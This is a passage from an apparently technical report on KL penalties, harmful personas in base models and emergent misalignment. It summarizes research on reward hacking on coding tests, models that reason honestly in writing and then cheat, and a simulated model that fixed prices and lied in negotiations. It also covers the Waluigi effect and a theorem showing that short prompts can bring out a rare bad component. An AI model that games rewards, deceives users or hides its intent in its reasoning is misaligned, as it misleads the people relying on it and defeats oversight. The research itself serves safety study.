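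*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same kind of plausible set to theories about the world. As long as the true theory stays in the set, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is at least as high as the real probability, and a system could use this estimate to block risky actions. The estimate again depends on how much prior weight the true theory receives. None of these projects trained a language model as a pessimistic imitator and used it as the reference policy for reinforcement learning, so the remedy has not yet been tested in the kind of experiment that produced the silent teacher.

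## Harmful characters in the pretrained distribution

The pessimistic imitator addresses uncertainty about what trustworthy people would do, but base models also learned to predict many people who weren't trustworthy. To predict web pages, novels and forum threads well, a network has to predict what swindlers, bullies and the hostile machines of science fiction would say next, and it reproduces them more accurately as its predictions improve. A policy that stays close to a base model is therefore close to a mixture of characters, some of them harmful.

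### The cost of imitating one character

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt x by picking a persona at random and writing as that persona would. If persona i has weight w_i and writes with distribution P_i, then for any persona k

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(y\mid x)\;\ge\;w_k\,P_k(y\mid x),$$

because no term in the sum is negative. The ratio of persona k's probability to the reference's can never exceed 1/w_k, and averaging its logarithm gives

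$$\mathrm{KL}(P_k\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;-\ln w_k.$$

A model that always imitates a persona with a weight of one in 10,000 therefore diverges from the base model by at most 9.2 nats over the whole response, however long. This is within the largest KL limit that Ziegler and colleagues set. Over 10,000 tokens, it averages less than 0.001 nats per token.

The KL divergence stops growing once a few sentences have made it clear that a swindler is talking, because the base model then predicts more swindling. The theorem on imitators by Cohen and colleagues relies on the same effect, but their imitator assigned probability to behavior that its demonstrators never showed, whereas the base model's training text does contain swindlers.

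Playing the persona occasionally is much cheaper. If a policy picks it 1% of the time and keeps the other personas in their original proportions, the divergence is at most the one between two coins with probabilities of 1% and 0.01%:

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.0001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.9999}\approx 0.036\ \text{nats}.$$

The policy won't switch to the persona unless the reward favors it. Switching completely is sure to raise the penalized objective if the persona's average reward exceeds the reference's by more than 9.2β points, which is 0.92 points at β = 0.1 and 0.28 at β = 0.03.

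### How training and prompts change the weights

When KL-penalized training reaches its optimum, the policy is still a mixture of the same personas, each tilted toward its own higher-scoring responses. The new weight of persona k is

$$w_k'=\frac{w_k}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_k}\!\left[e^{U/\beta}\right].$$

Training quickly reduces the weight of a rude persona that always scores badly. But if two personas have the same distribution of rewards, the ratio of their weights stays the same, just as it does for right and wrong answers when a verifier accepts both. An honest assistant and a dishonest one that behaves well throughout training have the same distribution of rewards, so training doesn't favor the honest one.

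Even before any fine-tuning, a prompt can change the weight the base model gives each persona. By Bayes' rule, the prompt multiplies a persona's odds by how much more likely the prompt is in that persona's texts than in other personas' texts. If a prompt is 1,000 times more likely in stories about treacherous machines, the weight of a persona from those stories rises from one in 10,000 to about 9%, and the maximum KL divergence needed to imitate it falls from 9.2 nats to 2.4. Since KL divergence compares the policy with the base model on the same prompt, a policy identical to the base model would have zero divergence and still show this persona about 9% of the time.

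Developers have used the same mechanism for good purposes. Before fine-tuning chatbots became common, they could turn a base model into a basic assistant by prompting it with conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully.

### Whether harmful characters tend to take over

From 2022, writers on AI alignment forums argued for treating a language model as a simulator. On this view, the network has no aims of its own and would continue a murderer's speech as readily as a saint's, while the characters in its text can plan, argue and lie. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 forum post named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games, applied this idea to chatbots. It claims that training a chatbot to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Its reasons are that specifying a character takes a lot of information but reversing one of its traits takes very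 little more, and that a hero in fiction usually comes with a villain.

The post also conjectures that bad characters are attractors, meaning that a long enough conversation will end with the model playing one. A polite reply could come from a villain pretending to be good, but one villainous line rules out a good character for the rest of the conversation, because a good character never acts villainously. The evidence was thin, mainly examples in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and stayed rude.

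A commenter answered with a counterexample in which the good character always writes A, the villain writes A or B with equal probability, and the two start with equal weights. Every A doubles the odds in favor of the good character, so the chance of ever seeing a B approaches 50%, not 100%. Others replied that a language model can use only a limited amount of text. If it uses only the last ten letters, the villain's weight never drops below 1/1,025, and a B will eventually appear. If the villain writes only B from then on, the model never returns to the good character.

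In that version the switch takes about 1,000 letters on average, but this number grows exponentially with the amount of text the model can see. With a window of 100 letters it would be around 10^30, so the limit on memory has little practical importance in this example. Each polite reply would be weaker evidence against a villain who slips less often, so that villain would be harder to rule out. The post's author accepted that the switch is not inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

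Another commenter pointed out that a deceptive character who behaves well in training gets no more reinforcement than an honest one, so it also doesn't follow that training makes chatbots worse. According to the formula for the new weights, training leaves the deceptive character's share relative to the honest one unchanged. Training therefore doesn't remove the deceptive character, but it doesn't favor it over the honest one either.

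### How much text it takes to bring out a bad component

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved theorems based on the mixture idea, using a framework they call behavior expectation bounds. They score every sentence from −1 to 1 for a behavior such as politeness, and split the model's distribution into a badly behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. They assume that each sentence from the bad component gives, on average, at least D nats of evidence that it came from that component. (They call this quantity β, but in this report β is the strength of a KL penalty.)

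Their main theorem states that some prompt will bring the model's average score to within ε of the bad component's level or below, and that the prompt needs a length of only

$$\frac{1}{D}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences. The method is to sample text from the bad component and use it as the prompt, so that the model concludes that this component is the one writing.

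For two behaviors in Llama models, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, they estimate ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and D at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives two to eight sentences, even though the bad component's weight is between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. The number of sentences grows only with the logarithm of the component's rarity, as does the KL budget needed to imitate it. By the mixture bound, a policy could imitate such a component all the time with a KL divergence of 18 to 30 nats. A budget of 10 nats would allow it in at least 36% of responses at the lowest weight and at least 59% at the highest.

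Common defenses lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't prevent the attack. A fixed opening instruction to behave well adds to the prompt roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. Best-of-n sampling adds ln n to the sum in brackets, so choosing the best-behaved of 1,000 responses adds 6.9 nats, or 1.4 sentences when D is 5. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more. This fits the commenter's counterexample better than the idea that good characters can only become less likely.

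To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly, sampled text from it, and gave that text to the ordinary chat model. The chat model's behavior moved toward the bad model's after about three sentences, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. Nobody can extract the true components of a language model, so the fine-tuned model was only a stand-in for one, and Wolf and colleagues call the values they got from it approximations.

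They also repeated the experiment on a base model, where D was about five times smaller. They conjecture that training on human preferences may make bad behavior rarer but also more distinctive, and so easier to bring out with a short prompt.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account of how such characters survive into finished chatbots. The three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. They say the idea isn't original and that they aim to name it and collect the evidence.

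Some of the evidence is behavior that later training gave no reason to expect. Asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", the stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training rewarded this goal, and think the network drew on AI characters in its pretraining data.

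Chatbots can also take on traits from descriptions alone. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as sabotaged code, makes a model broadly harmful, also fits the account, since a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general.

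Interpretability research provides evidence from inside the networks by looking for patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts. Some patterns are active when people in pretraining text are sarcastic or secretive, and artificially strengthening these patterns makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. One study found a direction in a network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and found the same direction in the base model, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Another study split a pattern for "evil" into parts for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, all of which respond to pretraining text on those subjects. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favor of their account.

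### Measurements on base models

None of this measures how much weight a real base model gives to harmful characters. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent measurements in *Alignment Pretraining*, using 6.9-billion-parameter models they trained from scratch. They told each base model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and offered two actions, one acceptable and one that would help the AI preserve itself, gain power or avoid oversight. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 questions from texts on AI safety.

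A base model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action on 45% of the questions drawn from articles and similar sources and 40% of those from textbooks. A matching model trained without AI-related text chose it on 31% and 22%, respectively.

These percentages don't measure persona weights. Each question was asked with its two options in both orders, so a model that ignored the content would choose the harmful option half the time, and a model that barely understood many of the questions could score 45%. The difference between 45% and 31% is better evidence because it came from changing what the model had read about AI. A forced choice also doesn't show how often a model would start scheming in text it wrote freely.

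Marks and colleagues tested a much stronger base model, the one behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, alongside the finished model. They gave each model a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip and stopped just before the result. In one version, heads meant working out a dice probability and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. Over 50 versions with different tasks, the base model typically gave the pleasant and unpleasant outcomes about equal probability. The finished model strongly favored the outcomes that led to tasks it preferred, and in the poisoning version it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The base model showed no bias for or against the harmful task, since equal odds are what a coin flip should give.

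### How far the persona account extends

One objection is that a weighted sum of characters may be only a metaphor. There are many ways to split the same distribution into components, and the Waluigi post's author acknowledged in the comments that this could make the theory "ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial".

This objection doesn't refute the KL argument, which doesn't depend on there being real characters inside the network. Take any set of responses with total probability w under the reference, such as those that begin by deceiving the user. A policy that always answers from this set, keeping the relative probabilities within it, has a divergence of exactly −ln w, however the network works and however long the responses are. The persona account adds the prediction that a deceptive opening tends to lead to more deception, which could be false for a particular network. If the aim is to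 match a real swindler instead of the network's version of one, the network's prediction errors add up, so the divergence can keep growing with the length of the response.

The harmful characters may also be incompetent. The Waluigi post, discussing prompts that flatter a chatbot, points out that a character with an IQ of 9,000 is almost certainly fictional, and that fictional geniuses make stupid mistakes when the plot requires it. A scheming machine modeled on bad science fiction might therefore scheme badly. Still, a harmful character doesn't need much skill to give dangerous medical advice, and pretraining text also includes competent dishonesty. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

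Characters may not explain what heavily trained models do. Networks that start with no knowledge of people have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behavior can develop without a persona to draw on. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much of this happens in chatbots, and are unsure which is right. At one end, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals.

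They give two reasons to expect personas to explain most of a chatbot's behavior. Later training may mostly bring out abilities that the base model already had, and reusing a ready-made model of human behavior is an easy way to satisfy the training objective. They think the first reason may weaken as reinforcement learning scales up, although they didn't notice the account's predictions getting worse during 2025, when such training grew substantially. They reject the strictest version of the account, in which a finished model is just the base model conditioned on new evidence. The coin-flip result counts against that version, because training had changed the model's predictions of a user's words as well as the Assistant's.

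If reinforcement learning does create new agency, a KL limit might constrain it better than it constrains inherited characters. Plans that no author in the training text would have written are likely to have a very low probability under the reference model, so producing them would add many nats to the KL divergence. An intermediate case is harder to catch. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could produce a lying Alice, or a simple mechanism that switches to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. With the switch, the chatbot deceives its users although neither character lies. By the mixture bound, the switch adds at most −ln w nats of KL divergence on questions about the Olympics, where w is Bob's weight on those questions, and none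 on other questions.

### Changing the pretraining text

Developers can respond to harmful characters by changing the base model's training data. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wrote harmful trigger phrases and used a language model to measure how likely each phrase was to follow a given document. They then removed the documents that made these phrases likely. A model trained on the remaining documents wrote less harmful text but did slightly worse on standard tests of prediction.

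Later methods try to keep the information in the documents they clean up. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes classifiers that score text for harm, and rewritten versions of harmful documents that explain what is wrong with the originals, so the model still learns the history or science they contain. Developers also filter for other reasons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Filters like these wouldn't remove a well-written novel about a treacherous computer.

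Tice and colleagues targeted such characters directly. To make the filtered model, they removed documents about AI and about sinister nonhuman intelligences, roughly 9% of the pretraining text. For two other models, they kept everything and added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training text. These included news articles, research papers and stories in which an AI faced the situations in the article-based questions. The AI always chose the harmful action in one model's documents and the acceptable action in the other's. They wrote no documents for the textbook questions.

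The last column of the table uses the article result to calculate the KL divergence a policy would need to choose the harmful action every time. This assumes, for simplicity, that the base model chose that action with the same probability on every question.

| Base model's training text | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions | Cost of always choosing harm (nats) |
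|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 0.80 |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% | 1.17 |
| Harmful AI added | 51% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 2.41 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because many of the added documents show an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had seen few examples of an AI in that situation. The improvement on textbook questions shows that the model learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. But those questions had the same format and came from the same question writer, so they don't test how the model would act in a long task.

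Better pretraining text strengthens a KL limit less than the drop in harmful choices suggests. Reducing harmful choices from 45% to 9% raises the KL divergence needed to always choose harm by only 1.6 nats. Even making a character 100 times rarer raises the upper bound on the KL divergence needed to imitate it by only 4.6 nats. Better pretraining text therefore helps most when the reward doesn't push toward harm, because the policy then starts from a better default and stays near it.

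### How well the changes last

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. The documents were almost as effective when used only in a short extra stage at the end of base training, which took less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After further training, the rate of harmful choices was 15.2% with the late documents and 13.2% with documents spread throughout. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

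The harmful documents had a less consistent effect. Marks and colleagues cite this work as showing that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign, but that held for only some of the versions Tice and colleagues tried. When they spread the documents throughout pretraining, the finished model made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. They suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

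They also found that the added documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. They trained each kind of model only once and didn't test reinforcement learning, the stage where a KL penalty applies.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also found that the timing of safety data affected how well safe behavior survived harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. With ordinary sampling, safe behavior survived best when the data was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With another way of generating text, introducing it from the start worked best.

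The most discouraging evidence comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026), which studied documents added between pretraining and fine-tuning. Models had to choose which ship to send on a trading run. Some were first trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both groups were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same ship. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the charter-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time, so the documents had determined a choice that the examples left open. But when 164 of the examples (2%) showed a dispatcher putting profit first, that rate fell to 13%.

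The documents also had a limited effect on obedience to rules that the examples never showed. Even when all the examples followed the charter, the model obeyed two such rules 53% of the time, up from 19% without the documents. For another model, Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%.

The effect nearly disappeared with reinforcement learning. In a third model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning and by 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Models that wrote out their reasoning first sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway. The experiments used an invented trading game, and Baines and colleagues say that their methods may differ from those of the leading AI companies.

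The two charter-trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air were also hard to tell apart in conversation. The version trained on the 164 profit-seeking examples could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as the other. A developer who chose a reference policy by asking models about their values could pick one that acts against the values it states, and a KL penalty would keep the trained policy close to that behavior.

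## Fine-tuning experiments on KL penalties and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning on a single narrow task can make an aligned chatbot broadly harmful. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with Python answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question about lifestyle. They called the effect emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes it from an ordinary jailbreak because the model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Researchers have since tested whether a KL penalty can prevent emergent misalignment.

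### How often it happens

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured broad misalignment in two open chat models. They asked the models eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold was meant to exclude gibberish.

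Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time. Training on the insecure code raised this to 4.0%, and training on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice raised it to 20% to 26%. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 4.2% with the code and 35% to 41% with the advice. Training the smaller model on correct code raised its rate to 1.3%, so the security flaws may not explain all of the increase from the insecure code.

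These rates depend on the test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that rates change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers.

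### Evidence that the harmful persona already existed

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

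The researchers looked for the cause of the misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many patterns. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text and compared how active each pattern was before and after fine-tuning. The pattern with the strongest effect on misalignment responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

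Wang and colleagues' explanation matches the persona selection model. A harmful persona learned in pretraining makes the bad training answers more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens it, and the persona's other habits appear along with the bad code or advice. Later work supports this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in open models to web documents about villains and domination. Strengthening single patterns produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting the relevant part of a model's internal activity before anyone had trained a misaligned version, which is better evidence that it existed before fine-tuning.

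Reinforcement learning can also bring out such a persona. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the model became more misaligned during training. It sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a full written answer, so Wang and colleagues think general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

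The effect also seemed easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments came largely from differences in the length of the training answers. After removing those differences, the experimenters could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

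### Reward hacking as the narrow misbehavior

Developers seldom train a chatbot on deliberately bad answers, but they may accidentally reward cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told models about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or through extra training documents, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

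Other models have shown a weaker or narrower effect. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main misalignment test, although it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona pattern also became more active.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, using open models and varying the KL penalty. In one version, the prompt described three cheats and told the model not to use them. They trained four models with penalty strengths β of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four learned to cheat at most of these values. In the runs they single out as the most misaligned, Olmo 7B's misalignment score averaged 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02. In a wider set of runs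 with Olmo 32B, which included β = 0.1, weaker penalties led to faster cheating and some misalignment.

These penalties were very weak compared with the reward. Passing the tests earned 4 points. If the reference policy had used a cheat once in a million attempts, always using it would add 13.8 nats of KL divergence, which subtracts only 0.28 points at β = 0.02. This comparison is rough because the training algorithm rescales rewards, but the gap is large. The experiment therefore shows that a KL penalty of ordinary strength can fail to stop reward hacking, but not whether a much stronger one would also fail.

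The penalty may also have made cheating harder to detect from the reasoning alone. At β = 0.02, the Olmo models more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. One possible reason is that the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the final code, so the policy can keep the KL divergence low by reasoning as the reference model would and changing only the final code. Golechha and colleagues compared very few runs and don't claim that the penalty caused the difference.

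The document-based version produced a higher average score, 12.8%, in one Olmo 7B model. That version had no KL penalty, so we can't tell whether one would have helped.

### Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning

Kaczér and colleagues ran the most thorough test of KL as a defense. They considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its chatbot on their own data and wants to prevent broad misalignment without blocking the customer's task. Training minimized the usual prediction loss on the harmful answers plus a weight, λ, times the divergence from the original chat model. They computed the divergence on the harmful training examples, so the penalty did not directly cover the general questions in the test. λ values are not comparable with β values in reinforcement learning, because λ sets the weight of divergence relative to prediction loss, while β sets it relative to reward.

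The table gives averages over the four harmful datasets for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column covers new questions in the same field as the training data, such as medicine. Harmful answers there count as a success because they show that the model learned the behavior in the customer's data.

| Penalty weight λ | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field |
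|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

A KL penalty weight of 0.1 removed 91% of the broad misalignment and 46% of the narrow misalignment. With a weight of 0.03, the model learned the narrow behavior almost fully but kept more than half of its broad misalignment. On the code data, however, a weight of 0.03 cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and barely changed the narrow rate. Results were similar for the 32-billion-parameter model, whose average broad misalignment fell from 30% to 2.8% with a weight of 0.1. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

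*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) may explain why a penalty computed on medical or legal questions also affects answers about ruling the world. In all 12 settings tested, fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. If the change spreads outward from the training prompts in this way, limiting it on those prompts would also limit it on others.

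Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers. The toxic persona pattern became more active when only 5% of the answers were bad, but the models did not give misaligned answers until the share was between 25% and 75%. A model can therefore be partly changed while its answers to general questions still look normal. A KL penalty might work by keeping the change too small for broad misalignment to show. If so, a good score on those questions would not prove that the model is unchanged.

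### Other defenses and their costs

Kaczér and colleagues compared the KL penalty with several alternatives:

- LDIFS penalizes changes in the network's internal activity instead of its output probabilities.
- Persona vectors add an "evil" direction to the network's activity during training, so that its weights don't have to change in that direction to fit the data.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is evil, and leaves that instruction out afterward.
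- Interleaving mixes ordinary helpful answers into the training data. Their improved version, Interleaving++, selects answers that an aligned model predicts much better than misaligned models do, and leaves out refusals.

The next table again averages results across the four datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model, with λ = 0.1 for KL and 5% extra data for interleaving. The KL figures differ slightly from those in the previous table because they come from a different set of results in the paper.

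| Defense | Misaligned, general | Misaligned, trained field | Incoherent, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty produced the most coherent answers but interfered most with learning in the trained field. Interleaving++ prevented slightly more of the broad misalignment and did not interfere with that learning, though many of the resulting answers were incoherent. Kaczér and colleagues recommend Interleaving++ as the best overall choice.

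They also tested how each defense affected harmless tasks. In the first, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions with the symbols' meanings rearranged, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three rearranged versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% to 1%, the same as before training. None of the other defenses they tested on this task reduced accuracy much compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

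With the penalty at the same weight, the model learned about half of the harmful advice and none of the rearranged arithmetic. The original chat model presumably gives nearly all its probability to the usual meaning of a plus sign, so any other meaning adds a lot of divergence at each step. Subtly bad medical advice adds less because it uses much the same words as good advice. A KL penalty can therefore block a harmless but unfamiliar skill more strongly than a harmful one that resembles normal behavior.

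The second task was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Before fine-tuning, the model got none of the answers exactly right. After fine-tuning, it got 44.6% right with the KL penalty and 41.6% without it. The answers were passages from the given text, so the model may already have been close to producing them. Kaczér and colleagues consider it an open question how much a KL penalty would harm performance on real customers' tasks.

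A third test used reinforcement learning on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a KL penalty, to 88% with β = 0.1 and to 78% with β = 0.3, but fell to 61% with β = 1.0. Persona vectors did even worse, leaving accuracy at 66% or 38%, depending on their strength. The training rewarded correct answers, so this test measured only how much each defense interfered with learning the task, not whether it prevents misalignment in reinforcement learning.

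*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff for subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The trait here was a tendency to give malicious responses. Raising the KL weight from 0.5 to 5.0 reduced misaligned answers from 26% to 3.6%, but it also reduced accuracy on the intended task from 99% to 88%. An alternative penalty, applied only when the model's internal activity moved too far in the direction associated with the trait, reduced misaligned answers to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. Unlike a KL penalty, this method requires a way to measure the particular trait.

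### What happens when the penalty ends

A KL penalty may suppress misalignment only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues report that *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment spreads again after very little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues explain that a model can fit the harmful data by becoming harmful in general or only in the field it is trained on, and that the general solution requires a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. On this account, the penalty forces the model toward the narrow solution, and training without the penalty then returns it to the general one.

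Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They tried several learning schedules to find a model that fit the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples.

This is a practical problem when training has several stages. A developer might use a KL penalty in one stage and drop it in the next, or a customer might continue training the model without it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a penalty that weakens gradually during training so that the model can learn its task. If the result from Soligo and colleagues carries over to subliminal learning, the end of such a schedule would be the riskiest part, because the penalty is weakest there.

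### How far a model moves when it becomes misaligned

None of these experiments has a published figure for the KL divergence between a chatbot before and after it becomes misaligned. Such a figure would show directly whether a given KL budget rules out the change. Golechha and colleagues tracked KL divergence during training, but they report misalignment by penalty strength, not by the divergence reached.

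The misalignment rates give a minimum for the KL divergence, through the two-group inequality for rare behaviors. Raising the rate from 0.08% to 4.0%, as the insecure code did in the smaller Qwen model, requires an average of at least 0.12 nats per answer on the test questions. Raising it to 25.3%, as the legal advice did, requires at least 1.24 nats. A policy that always gave misaligned answers would need at least 7.1 nats, which is still within the largest target that Ziegler and colleagues set. A budget of one nat on these questions would therefore rule out a rate as high as the legal advice produced. A budget of two nats can't rule it out in principle, but it might have excluded these particular models, which probably moved much further than the minimum because fine-tuning changed other things too. The legal advice, for example, raised the share of incoherent answers from 1% to 23%.

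*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. Across 50 pairs of prewritten answers, fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one by an average of 0.41 to 0.47. This shift is related to KL divergence but is not the same measure, because a KL divergence would average over the fine-tuned model's own outputs. The experimenters also chose the pairs from the outputs of only one of the three models.

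The choice of reference policy also limits what we can conclude about KL penalties in general from the supervised tests. Kaczér and colleagues measured divergence from a chat model that almost never gave misaligned answers, so a strong penalty pulled the policy back toward good behavior. If the reference were a base model that often continued a prompt in the voice of a harmful character, the same penalty would preserve that tendency, just as it preserves the share of wrong answers that pass a verifier.

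The choice of starting model may matter more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues compared safety-trained models with "helpful-only" versions, which had not learned to refuse harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning on bad answers, the two versions of GPT-4o were about equally misaligned. After reinforcement learning, the helpful-only version of o3-mini was substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behavior matters more in reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own outputs. If they are right, supervised experiments understate how much the safety of KL-penalized reinforcement learning depends on the starting model.

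## Stricter measures of closeness and bounded rewards

A policy can make a rare response thousands of times more common while its KL divergence from the base model stays small, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the increase. Researchers have proposed measures of divergence that grow faster with the increase, limits on the increase itself, and limits on the reward. Most of these give stronger guarantees than a limit on KL divergence, but the strictest can block ordinary improvements.

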